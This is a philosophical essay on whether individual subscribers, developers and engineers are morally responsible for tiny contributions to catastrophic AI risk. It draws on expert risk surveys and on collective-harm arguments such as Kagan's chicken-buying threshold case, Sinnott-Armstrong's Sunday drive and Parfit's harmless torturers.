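# Small contributions to catastrophic AI risk: do individuals have a duty not to make them?

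## The argument that small contributions to AI risk are wrong

Many of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) believe that it could cause a catastrophe. According to NDTV, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed in 2023 that the risk of human extinction from AI belongs alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Catastrophic risk here means the chance of an event that kills or permanently disempowers a large part of humanity. The risk is existential if the event would end humanity or its prospects.

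A handful of companies build the most powerful AI systems, but they depend on very many other people. Customers pay monthly for a chatbot, software firms build products on a company's models, and engineers and researchers do the technical work. Almost all of these people contribute very little to whatever danger there is. Moral philosophers have argued for decades about cases in which many people together cause or risk a serious harm that no single person seems to affect. For AI, the question is whether a contribution is wrong when its effect on the risk is tiny and uncertain.

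### The argument and four replies

The case for saying that it is wrong runs as follows:

1. The development of advanced AI carries a non-negligible chance of catastrophe.
2. A person who pays for AI, builds on it or works on it adds to that chance, or joins the group of people who create it.
3. Adding to such a chance, or joining the group that creates it, is wrong without sufficient justification.
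4. Therefore the person's act is wrong unless she has sufficient justification.

Premise 2 offers two routes to the conclusion, which need different defences. The causal route is that the act makes a catastrophe slightly more likely. The other is that the act makes a person complicit, which means responsible for a wrong that other people carry out, through taking part in it or assisting it. An engineer whose absence would change nothing does not make a catastrophe more likely, but may still be complicit.

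Premise 3 extends the familiar duty not to harm others to cover the chance of harm. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, state the familiar duty as one not to harm others actively or unjustifiably, and ground it in people's right not to be harmed or wronged. The extension is open to dispute, since people expose one another to small dangers all the time.

Someone who rejects the conclusion can reply in four ways. She can deny that her act makes any difference, because the risk would be the same without it, which philosophers call the inefficacy objection. She can grant that it makes a difference but argue that the probability is too small to count. She can hold that imposing a risk of this size on other people is permissible, as driving a car is. Or she can accept that the risk needs a justification and argue that the act does more good than harm. People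 inside AI companies already use versions of these replies. The commentary on NDTV lists three reasons they give for continuing: the benefits of AI may outweigh the risks, nobody can learn to make dangerous systems safe without building them, and a rival will build them anyway.

### Expected value and the effect of one act

Whether one subscription does any harm depends on which quantity one measures. Suppose that 100 million people subscribe to a company's chatbot, and that their money speeds up its research enough to raise the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. (These figures are hypothetical.) The expected harm of the subscriptions is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the harm in it. Here that comes to

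0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million deaths.

Expected value is calculated the same way but also counts good outcomes. If the same money also pays for medical research that saves an expected 10 million lives, the subscriptions do more good than harm in expectation. The last of the four replies then succeeds, at least for someone who thinks lives saved can offset lives put at risk.

Dividing 8 million deaths by 100 million subscribers gives an average of 0.08 deaths each. That is as much expected harm as an 8% chance of killing one person, which few people would accept for the sake of a chatbot. The argument's force comes from this expected harm. The reply is that each subscriber's share of the added probability, only one in 100 billion, is too small to count.

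The average share may also be the wrong number, because it can differ from the marginal effect, which is the difference one person's act makes to the outcome, or to its probability, given what everyone else does. If the risk rises in proportion to revenue, the marginal effect of a subscription equals the average share. If investors replace any revenue the company loses, the marginal effect is zero. If the company orders a new data centre only when revenue passes some threshold, most subscriptions have no effect, but the rare one that takes revenue past the threshold has a large effect. So a subscriber cannot calculate her effect by dividing the total, or assume that it is zero just because the total is large.

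A real expected harm gives her a pro tanto reason not to subscribe, meaning a reason that other reasons can outweigh. She has a duty in the full sense only if that reason still prevails after the weighing. She can therefore have some reason to cancel a subscription without having a duty to do so, and much of the argument about individual responsibility goes wrong by treating these as the same claim.

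### The problem of many hands

The complicity version of the argument is connected to an older debate about responsibility in large organisations. Thompson (1980), a political theorist, observed that it is hard to hold any one official morally responsible for the decisions of a modern state because many officials contribute to them in many ways. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he defined this problem of many hands as "the difficulty of assigning responsibility in organizations" to which many individuals contribute.

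One common response holds the person at the top responsible for everything, and another holds the group as a whole responsible. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each official by a causal criterion, whether she contributed to the outcome, and a volitional one, whether she did so knowingly and freely. An official can answer the first by denying that her contribution mattered, and the second by pleading ignorance or compulsion. Thompson wanted to establish when such excuses remove responsibility and when they only reduce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* points out that blaming the group can be unjust to members who did not directly cause the harm, but that refusing to blame it may leave nobody with a reason to prevent the next harm.

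Porter and colleagues regard AI as an exacerbated case of the problem of many hands, and they adopt a causal test that helps answer the excuse that one's contribution did not matter. On this test, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. If three people push a stalled car that any two of them could move, the car would have moved without any one of them. But each belongs to a pair that could move the car and could not do so without her, so all three count as causes. The inefficacy objection therefore does not show, by itself, that a person is not a cause. However, a person can be a cause without doing anything wrong, as the three people pushing the car are, and Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as only a necessary condition of moral responsibility.

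Blame of this kind is for a harm that has already happened. No AI catastrophe has happened, and after an extinction nobody would be left to assign blame. A subscriber or an engineer needs to know what to do now, and whether they deserve blame may not settle that. Someone who helped to build early systems without knowing the danger may deserve no blame and still have a duty to stop. If 100 million people share the blame for something, each may deserve very little, but the reason against each person's act does not become weaker just because many others do the same. Its strength depends on what the act does, or on whether taking part is wrong in itself.

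### How likely is a catastrophe?

Premise 1 is an empirical claim that nobody can check against past frequencies, so the available numbers are opinions. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) reports that in the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. When AI Impacts asked directly about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Answers varied widely, with the middle 90% of the 1,321 responses running from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

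AI Impacts asked the question again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median answer had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on these figures. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and the surveyors think the sample has too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less in the venues from which the names came. The answers also depend heavily on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) highlights two questions from the 2023 survey. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they gave even odds of every occupation being automated only by 2116. People whose dates move by 69 years between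 two similar questions probably do not hold a precise view about extinction either. An article in Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, criticised the framing of the extinction question itself.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% when the organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk asked their audience a slightly altered version of the question, but people who go to such events are often already worried. Asking AI systems doesn't settle the matter either. Kauk asked 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%, with far less spread than among the researchers. He doubts that these are independent judgments, since the models probably repeat published polls and other human writing.

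Forecasters who separate slow from rapid progress give lower numbers for the near term. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and at 1% and 10% if it progresses rapidly by 2030. Even 0.08% implies an expected 640,000 deaths if the catastrophe kills a tenth of 8 billion people, so premise 1 does not depend on the frightening estimates. For small contributors, the gap between the scenarios is more informative than either figure alone, because money and labour contribute to the risk largely by speeding up progress. The gap is only a rough guide, because the forecasters did not estimate how much of it any group of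 customers or employees causes.

Individual estimates vary much more. They drew wide attention in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives 10–25% to things going "really, really badly", a vaguer outcome than extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects higher figures, including about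 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with no stated time horizon, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These numbers refer to different outcomes, periods and conditions, so averaging them would make little sense.

At the other end, at least one in twenty of the researchers in the 2023 survey put the risk at or near 0%. Klainerman, a mathematician, gives no number but calls the fear of extinction widely exaggerated. He argues that existing systems improve parts of themselves within frameworks that humans design, and that nobody has shown how this could become a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that an AI system could easily produce a working pathogen, because so many physical steps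 have to go right. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that the predictions are not falsifiable. Both spoke to Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

The sceptics weaken particular stories about how humanity could end, but they do less to show that the probability is negligible. That is itself a strong claim, and it too has no observed frequency to support it. Klainerman himself worries about people using AI to concentrate power or exercise force, and about errors and failures of control. It is reasonable to conclude that premise 1 is plausible, and that the probability is uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

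### Whom do experts hold responsible?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) covers both the size of the danger and who should deal with it. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, out of 24 kinds of AI risk, participants spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years to 2030. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

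| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. With mitigation, five did, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

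These percentages measure something much broader than the forecasts above. A catastrophe in this study could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy. A very expensive series of cyberattacks would qualify without coming close to disempowering humanity. The 24 figures also cannot be added up, since the same disaster could fall under several headings. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom volunteered, and that such people tend to give higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record. The study supports the claim that informed people take large harms from AI seriously, but it is weak evidence about extinction.

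The experts agreed more about responsibility. They rated general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies as highly or primarily responsible for nearly all the risks. They gave users and affected members of the public at most moderate responsibility, although they considered these groups the most vulnerable. (In their discussion, Saeri and colleagues describe users' ratings slightly differently, as moderate to high for many risks.) One participant wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

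This counts in a chatbot subscriber's favour, but it does not clear her. Each rating combined an actor's obligation to address a risk, its ability to do so and its causal influence on the harm, without separating the three. An actor with little power to reduce a danger can still have a reason not to add to it. The high rating for developers applies to companies, and a company acts through thousands of employees, most of whom could say that somebody else was responsible. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", where many actors share responsibility and, as a result, none of them holds it.

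## Buying a chicken or taking a pleasure drive: the expected effect of one act among millions

A shopper who buys a chicken can claim, as the chatbot subscriber does, that her purchase made no difference. Philosophers have argued about the shopper's case for more than forty years, and it is easier to study than the subscriber's because people know roughly how shops order food. Most of the argument has been among consequentialists, who judge acts only by their consequences. The inefficacy objection is a bigger problem for them than for anyone else, because if one purchase changes nothing, they have no grounds for objecting to it, even if they believe that factory farming as a whole does far more harm than good. But the size of the effect matters to anyone who counts harm to others as a reason against an act.

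### The threshold argument

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than a shopper enjoys eating it, and asks what one purchase does to the number of chickens that farms raise. He grants that the butcher does not ring the farm after every sale. Chickens arrive in crates of, say, 25, and the butcher orders another crate when he has sold 25. So 24 sales out of 25 have no effect on his orders, and the remaining one condemns 25 more birds. A shopper who does not know how many chickens the butcher has sold since his last order has a 1 in 25 chance of making the sale that triggers the next one. Her expected effect is

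1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken.

If the butcher orders a crate of N chickens after every N sales, each purchase has a 1/N chance of triggering an order for N birds, so its expected effect is one bird whatever the size of the crate. Kagan only needs the number of sales that triggers an order to roughly match the number of birds in it. The butcher's own interests make this likely, since he would have rotting stock if he kept ordering more than he sold and would run out if he kept ordering less.

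The batches can be very large. Alastair Norcross, another defender of the argument, supposes that the poultry industry responds only when 10,000 people give up chicken. If each of them used to eat 25 chickens a year, one person who gives up chicken has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year, or 25 birds a year in expectation. The philosopher Richard Chappell calls treating such a chance as no chance the fallacy of rounding to zero (*Five Fallacies of Collective Harm*, 2021).

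Kagan's first version contains a mistake, which he corrects. Suppose 67 people buy a chicken on the same day. The 50th sale prompts the order for a second crate, but if the 50th buyer had stayed at home, the next customer would have made the 50th sale. The butcher orders two crates whether he makes 66 sales or 67, so none of the 67 buyers makes a difference. If exactly 50 people buy, all 50 make a difference, since 49 sales would have led to only one crate. A purchase therefore makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, and a shopper who knows nothing about the total should again put the chance of that at 1 in 25.

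The buyer might, however, know how many other people are buying. Kagan imagines that a group called the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption phones her and proves that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. Her purchase would be one of 67, so its expected effect on chickens is zero. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist then has no objection to it, leaving aside any influence she has on other shoppers. He does not appeal instead to her average share of the harm, because he thinks that shares give wrong answers. If five people together save 25 lives and four could have done it without the fifth, each has a share of five lives, but the fifth should still have gone to save one other person who was dying elsewhere.

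### Slack in the supply chain

Real shoppers may have other evidence with much the same effect as the phone call. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, gives the example of Richard, who makes paper T-shirts in his basement. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them, and sells the rest cheaply to a neighbour who burns them in his stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month. Crossing that threshold would add 5,000 T-shirts. A customer who reasoned like Kagan's shopper would give herself a 1 in 5,000 chance of crossing it and an expected effect of one T-shirt. But she knows from Richard's sales record that he will not come close to 18,000.

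A rough calculation shows the size of the error. Suppose monthly sales follow a bell curve with an average of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, which is more variation than the record suggests. The chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a T-shirt this month is then about 1 in 80 billion. Multiplying this chance by 5,000 gives an expected effect of less than a ten-millionth of a T-shirt.

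Budolfson thinks that food supply chains resemble Richard's basement. Supermarkets and wholesalers sell meat that has passed its date to dog-food plants, or to renderers who turn it into animal feed. The quantities may be small, but as long as this slack reliably exists at every stage, it absorbs a small change in demand before the change reaches a farm. Even a change that did reach ranchers might not affect production much. American ranchers who own their land, he says, tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford to feed and accept whatever price they get. Those who lease grazing land from the government put as many animals on it as their permits allow. Even if a purchase raised the price of cattle by a cent, it would hardly change the size of a herd.

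His comparison with electricity is less convincing. He argues that switching off the lights at home has essentially no expected effect on how much electricity plants generate, because the change is too small for a producer to measure. But grid operators must constantly match generation to consumption, so a lower load means less generation on average, even if no one can detect a single household's effect.

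Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that slack moves thresholds further apart without removing them. A wholesaler who can absorb a 1,000-chicken drop in sales cannot absorb every larger drop, and when he does cut his order, he will probably cut it by a lot. Kagan's argument already allows for thresholds that shoppers very rarely cross, provided that the effect of crossing one grows as the chance shrinks. Budolfson uses the example of ranchers to argue that the effect does not grow. Hedden answers that the example shows this only for the short term. A bad year leaves ranchers with less money for the next one, discourages newcomers, and leads some existing ranchers to invest elsewhere, perhaps in sheep for wool.

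Hedden also explains the T-shirt case differently. He thinks the customer's expected effect is tiny because she knows how far away the threshold is, which she could not infer from the slack alone. The bell curve supports this. If Richard's printing rule stays the same but average sales are 18,000, the chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy is about 1 in 1,250, and the expected effect of one purchase is four T-shirts, well above the average of one. Voters are often in the position of Richard's usual customers, since they know from polls whether an election is close. Hedden doubts that any shopper knows as much about chickens. He thinks that even industry experts could not say where the thresholds lie once long-term effects are included.

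Chappell's *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) raises another difficulty for Budolfson. If some realistic number of people could get through the slack by no longer buying chicken, then a group of that size has a reason to stop, and it would be odd if the group's expected effect were unconnected to what its members do. If no realistic number would be enough, the group has no reason to stop either, and there is no longer a puzzle about how many people together do a harm that none of them seems to do alone.

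Hedden concedes that part of Budolfson's objection is correct: nobody can prove without looking at the facts that the expected effect of a purchase equals the average. He also concedes that a producer could deliberately arrange his business so that demand stays far from any threshold, though he doubts that this happens in a market with many independent producers. A more ordinary reason to expect an effect of less than one bird is that when one buyer drops out, the price falls a little and other people buy slightly more.

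None of this is enough to justify buying the chicken. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, as Hedden thinks plausible, then an expected effect of 0.01 birds counts decisively against the purchase. Slack would have to reduce the effect a hundredfold to change that conclusion. Budolfson gives good reasons to expect some reduction, and he believes it is enormous, but he does not measure it.

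### Harms without a sharp threshold

The argument also needs a threshold. Kagan sorts collective harms into two groups: those in which some act triggers the harm, and those in which every act seems to make a difference too small for anyone to notice. Expected value deals with the first group. It seems useless for the second, because if no act makes things worse, each act has zero chance of doing so, and its expected harm is zero however large the total harm is. Kagan responds by denying that cases of the second kind are possible.

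Julia Nefsky challenged this denial in a 2011 reply to Kagan. In one of her examples, two poor communities have an equal claim to a supply of clean water, so a fair division gives each about half. Moving one drop from one community to the other does not make the division less fair, but moving enough drops, one after another, makes it obviously unjust. She concluded that Kagan had not shown that some drop must make the difference. In *The Problem of Collective Impact* (2016), she again held that some acts have no chance of making a difference.

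In *No Free Lunch*, Barnett restates Kagan's proof about pain using a thirsty traveller. The traveller says that she is in pain when her canteen is empty. If one more drop never changes how she feels, it should never change what she says, so she should still say that she is in pain after drinking a full pint drop by drop. This is absurd, so some drop must have changed how she felt.

Nefsky's reply, as Barnett explains it, depends on whether the argument is about the traveller's feelings or her words. If it is about her feelings, it is a version of the sorites paradox, in which removing one hair never seems to make a man bald, although removing all of them does. Not everyone thinks the paradox proves there is a single hair whose loss makes him bald. If the argument is about her words, her answer must change at some drop, but people's reports of pain are imperfect indicators of what they feel.

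Barnett's own argument avoids both problems. Ten thousand thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, one on each step. The canteen on the bottom step holds one drop, the next holds two, and so on up to a full pint of 10,000 drops. The traveller at the bottom suggests that she move to the top while everyone else moves down one step. Each of the others loses a single drop. If a drop never matters, nobody is worse off, she is much better off, and the group suffers less. Yet there is still one traveller on every step, so if they all experience thirst in the same way, the total suffering cannot have changed. A drop must therefore sometimes matter. In *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson show how to strengthen this argument but also suggest how its opponents could resist it.

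Hedden reaches a similar conclusion more directly. If state A is exactly as painful as state B, and B is exactly as painful as C, then A is exactly as painful as C. So a series of states cannot go from no pain to agony if each is exactly as painful as the one before. It can if each is *almost* exactly as painful as the one before, and a person in pain may well be unable to tell the difference. Hedden says the same about fairness. If enough drops make the division unfair, some drop made it slightly less fair, even if nobody could say which.

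Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, argues that the leading theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every case of collective harm, but that crossing it need not be perceptible. If so, Kagan's argument remains incomplete for anyone who holds that only perceptible differences matter morally. The next case, Derek Parfit's harmless torturers, raises the question of whether they are right.

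Hedden finds a different gap. Two outcomes may be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equally good. A little extra warming may make some people less comfortable and others more comfortable, with no precise way to weigh one effect against the other. A long series of such changes could turn a good climate into a terrible one without any single change making things worse.

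His solution does not use thresholds. Suppose that n people can each do something harmful, and that one of them thinks every number of others, from 0 to n − 1, is equally likely to do it. The total will be between 1 and n if she does it too, and between 0 and n − 1 if she does not. These ranges differ only at their ends, so by acting she replaces a 1/n chance of the best outcome, in which nobody acts, with a 1/n chance of the worst, in which everybody does. That is a bad exchange however one compares the outcomes in between.

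But a driver knows that about as many people will drive this year as last, so she does not think it equally likely that nobody else will drive and that everybody will. Hedden admits that when the probabilities are uneven, the result depends on the details. It seems reasonable to expect the result to hold if the number of other drivers could, for all she knows, fall anywhere in a range wide enough that the top would be clearly worse than the bottom, though that would need its own proof. Nefsky showed that there was a gap in Kagan's argument, and Barnett and Hedden give good reasons to think that it can be filled for harms like thirst and pain. For climate change, Hedden allows that there may be no single step that makes things worse. The case against the driver then depends on how uncertain she is about what other people will do.

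### The Sunday drive

Some contributions to climate change work much like buying a chicken. *Vagueness and Making a Difference* considers a seat on a transatlantic flight alongside factory-farmed meat, and an airline presumably adds flights only when enough people want seats. A drive in one's own car is different because it emits carbon dioxide immediately, whether or not any seller responds to demand.

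The best-known defence of the driver is Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *It's Not My Fault* (2005), which asks whether it is wrong to take a fuel-hungry car out for fun on a Sunday afternoon. He accepts that climate change is serious and that governments have a duty to act on it. But he argues that the drive "causes no harm to anyone" (quoted in Barnett), because people suffer from storms, floods, droughts and heat waves rather than from warming as such, and nobody can trace any of those events to one drive. He compares the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is about to flood anyway.

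He thinks an act can cause a harm without being necessary for it. If five people are pushing a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, and three would be enough, a sixth who joins in is still a cause of the death. But the sixth person intends the harm and is doing something unusual, and neither is true of the Sunday driver. He considers a series of other moral principles and finds that none shows that the drive is wrong. He concludes that the driver's duty is to press for better laws, and that she may still take her Sunday drive in the meantime.

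He is right that nobody can trace a particular harm to one drive, but that doesn't rule out expected harm. Kagan's shopper cannot trace a bird's suffering to her purchase either. If the drive makes floods or heat waves slightly more likely or more severe, it has an expected harm even if nobody can identify a victim. The comparison with the flooding river works only if the extra water doesn't affect the depth or the chance of the flood, which is the point in dispute.

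In *How Harmful Are the Average American's Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* (2011), the philosopher John Nolt estimated that an average American is responsible, over a lifetime, for about one two-billionth of the emissions causing current and near-term climate change. He then supposed that all those emissions together will kill or seriously harm four billion people over the next thousand years, which would be about 4% of the people alive in that time. Dividing four billion by two billion gives two victims, and he concluded that the average American's emissions cause the suffering or death of one or two people.

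Nolt called the estimate crude. The figure of four billion is closer to an assumption than a measurement, and the estimate changes in proportion to it. "Serious harm" covers both a death and a period of suffering. Nolt also divides the total harm among the people who emit, which assumes that the marginal effect of a person's emissions equals the average share.

Avram Hiller, in *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility*, also from 2011, scaled Nolt's result down to a single outing and concluded that the expected effect of a Sunday drive is about as bad as ruining someone's afternoon. A simple calculation gives the same order of magnitude. A car that does 20 miles to the gallon emits about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide on a 25-mile drive. An American who emits 20 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year for 80 years emits 1,600 tonnes, so the drive is about 1/145,000 of her lifetime emissions.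 If those lifetime emissions deprive one person of a whole life of 80 years, or about 700,000 hours, then the drive's share of that loss is nearly five hours.

Other assumptions lead to a much smaller loss. In his 2012 book *Climate Matters*, the philosopher John Broome estimated that the lifetime emissions of a typical person in a rich country, about 800 tonnes, destroy a little more than six months of healthy human life. He used the World Health Organization's figures for death and disease caused by climate change. At that rate, the same 25-mile drive destroys three to four minutes of healthy life. Nolt's figure is about eighty times higher, mainly because he counts a thousand years of harm, while the World Health Organization's figures cover a much shorter period and a limited list of causes.

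Broome's *Against Denialism* (2019) replies to philosophers who deny that one person's emissions do any harm. He points out that the atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny disturbance grows until, some decades later, the weather everywhere differs from what it would have been. Storms then hit different places and kill different people. A Sunday drive will therefore almost certainly lead to somebody's death eventually, and save somebody else.

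This kind of harm would be a poor reason for staying at home, because a walk in the park disturbs the air too, and as far as anyone can tell, these random effects are as likely to save lives as to take them. Unlike the walk, the drive also emits carbon dioxide, which makes the outcome slightly worse on average. Broome's case against the drive rests on this expected harm, since the chaos shows only that one drive changes something.

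Inferring the marginal effect from the average is easier to defend for emissions than for chickens. Warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so an extra tonne warms the planet about as much as the average tonne. If damage grows faster than temperature, as many economists think, an extra tonne now does more harm than the average tonne has done. However, when one driver buys less petrol, the price falls slightly and others buy a little more. This reduces the estimated harm of a drive, but not to zero.

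So the claim that the drive does no harm is hard to defend. Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion that it breaches no duty is easier to defend, because it depends on how large the expected harm is. An afternoon's pleasure may justify an expected loss of a few minutes to somebody else, particularly if the driver offsets her emissions, but an expected loss of five hours is much harder to justify. On either estimate, the expected harm gives her a pro tanto reason not to drive, and whether that reason amounts to a duty remains open.

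### Three shapes of collective harm

The chicken and the drive require different calculations because total harm grows in steps with chicken purchases and more or less continuously with driving. In a third case, which neither example illustrates well, the harm is a single event that becomes more likely as activity increases.

| Shape | What more activity does | Expected harm of one act |
|---|---|---|
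| Stepwise | Adds nothing until the total crosses a threshold, then adds a lot | Chance of crossing a threshold × harm added by crossing it |
| Continuous | Adds a little harm each time | The small addition itself |
| Single event | Raises the probability of one large harm | Rise in probability × the whole harm |

In a footnote, Kagan mentions a case close to a single-event harm, in which each person has an objective 1/n chance of triggering a bad result, whatever the others do. The size of the cohort does not matter in this case, though it did in the butcher example.

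In a simple model, n people each have an independent chance q of setting off the event, so the chance that it happens is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. One more person adds q × (1 − q)ⁿ, which is her own chance multiplied by the chance that nobody else sets it off. She adds 0.9q if the others together create a 10% risk, and 0.1q if they create a 90% risk. Her effect is negligible compared with q only when the event is nearly certain without her. On this model, someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe therefore cannot excuse herself by saying that it will happen anyway.

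An AI catastrophe is most naturally of this kind. Money and labour can bring more powerful AI systems sooner and leave less time to make them safe, which changes how likely humanity is to lose control of one. A single subscription does not cause a tiny fraction of that loss of control or of a death. The gap between the Forecasting Research Institute's slow and rapid scenarios is consistent with this view. Some harms from AI work differently. Power could become steadily more concentrated in a few companies, for example, and fraud is a large number of separate harms.

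Nefsky's objection has much less force when the harm is a single event. It applies to small changes in things like pain and fairness, where people can reasonably doubt that a small change makes things worse at all. Extinction is not vague in that way, and its probability can rise without anyone feeling the difference. Knowing what other people will do doesn't excuse the individual either. The phone call from the Friends of Chicken Consumption cleared Kagan's shopper completely, because once she knew about the other 66 purchases, nothing was left to chance. But in the simple model, a subscriber who knew exactly what every other subscriber would do would still add to the risk.

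The expected harm of a contribution is the probability a person should assign, on her evidence, to crossing the threshold for catastrophe, multiplied by the size of the catastrophe. This holds even if, as one might object, nothing here is really a matter of chance. Hedden suspects as much about the global economy, where an act may be at a threshold or not, without anyone knowing which. If the same is true of AI, almost every contribution falls short of a hidden threshold, but a person who cannot know where it is has only her evidence to go on.

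The simple model does leave out how a contribution affects the risk, and Budolfson's objection applies again here. A subscriber's payment affects the risk indirectly, through a company whose spending probably rises in steps. If investors would make up for lost revenue, they would provide the same kind of slack as Richard's neighbour with his stove. Whether they would depends on the particular company's finances and can't be determined from the number of its customers alone.

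## The harmless torturers: wrongdoing without a perceptible difference

If investors would replace every dollar that a subscriber withholds, her payment does not increase the expected harm. Anyone who still thinks the payment is wrong needs another reason, most likely one based on what she and the other subscribers do together.

The best-known test of that idea comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in the third chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim who starts the day in mild pain. In what Parfit calls the Bad Old Days, each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim cannot notice the effect of any single turn, but after a thousand turns he is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as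 much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

Parfit holds that each of these "harmless" torturers acts just as wrongly as he did in the Bad Old Days. Few people would disagree, but it is hard to say why each one acts wrongly, since he can truthfully claim that no victim would have noticed his absence.

### Mistakes in moral arithmetic

Parfit thinks that people excuse such acts because they make mistakes in moral arithmetic. One mistake is to credit each person with an equal share of the total effect. In Parfit's case of five rescuers, which is much like Kagan's, this gives a person too much credit because four would have been enough. In another of his cases, it gives too little. Four people can save a hundred lives, but only if all four take part, and one of them could instead save fifty other people on her own. Her share of the joint rescue is 25 lives, which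 implies that she should leave, even though fifty more people would die if she did. Parfit thinks she should instead compare what happens if she joins with what happens if she doesn't. Each of the four then counts as saving a hundred lives, although only a hundred people are rescued in all. For the same reason, an engineer whose work was indispensable to a dangerous system could not reduce the harm attributed to her by dividing it among two thousand colleagues.

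Parfit also argues that it is a mistake to look only at the effects of single acts. Suppose two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Given what the other does, neither gunman makes a difference to whether the man dies. If only the effects of each act counted, neither would have done anything wrong, which is absurd.

Other mistakes come from ignoring effects because they are small. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus may delay a thousand people by two seconds each. Nobody would complain about two seconds, but the delays add up to more than half an hour. If most commuters dismiss such delays as trivial, they all spend longer on the road. Parfit also thinks people wrongly ignore tiny chances of enormous harm, which raise separate problems.

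Effects that nobody can notice are more controversial, because it is plausible that a pain cannot get worse unless the person in pain could tell. Parfit tests this by imagining a thousand wounded, thirsty men in a desert and a thousand altruists, each of whom can pour a pint of water into a cart to be shared equally among the men. Once a hundred altruists have contributed, each man will get a tenth of a pint, and he could not notice the extra thousandth of a pint that each further contribution gives him. If relief that nobody can notice is no relief, the remaining nine hundred pints do nothing for the men. That is as absurd as saying that a thirsty traveller would still be in pain after drinking a full pint.

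Parfit, like Hedden, concludes that a pain can change by less than a person can notice. How bad a pain is depends on how much the person minds it, he argues, and people make small errors when they report their own experiences. The torturers' acts are then easy to condemn. Each adds, on average, a thousandth of a severe torture to each of a thousand victims:

1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 severe torture,

which is what he inflicted in the Bad Old Days. Someone who still insists that only noticeable pain counts must say that no torturer adds anything, and must explain the wrong by what the torturers do together.

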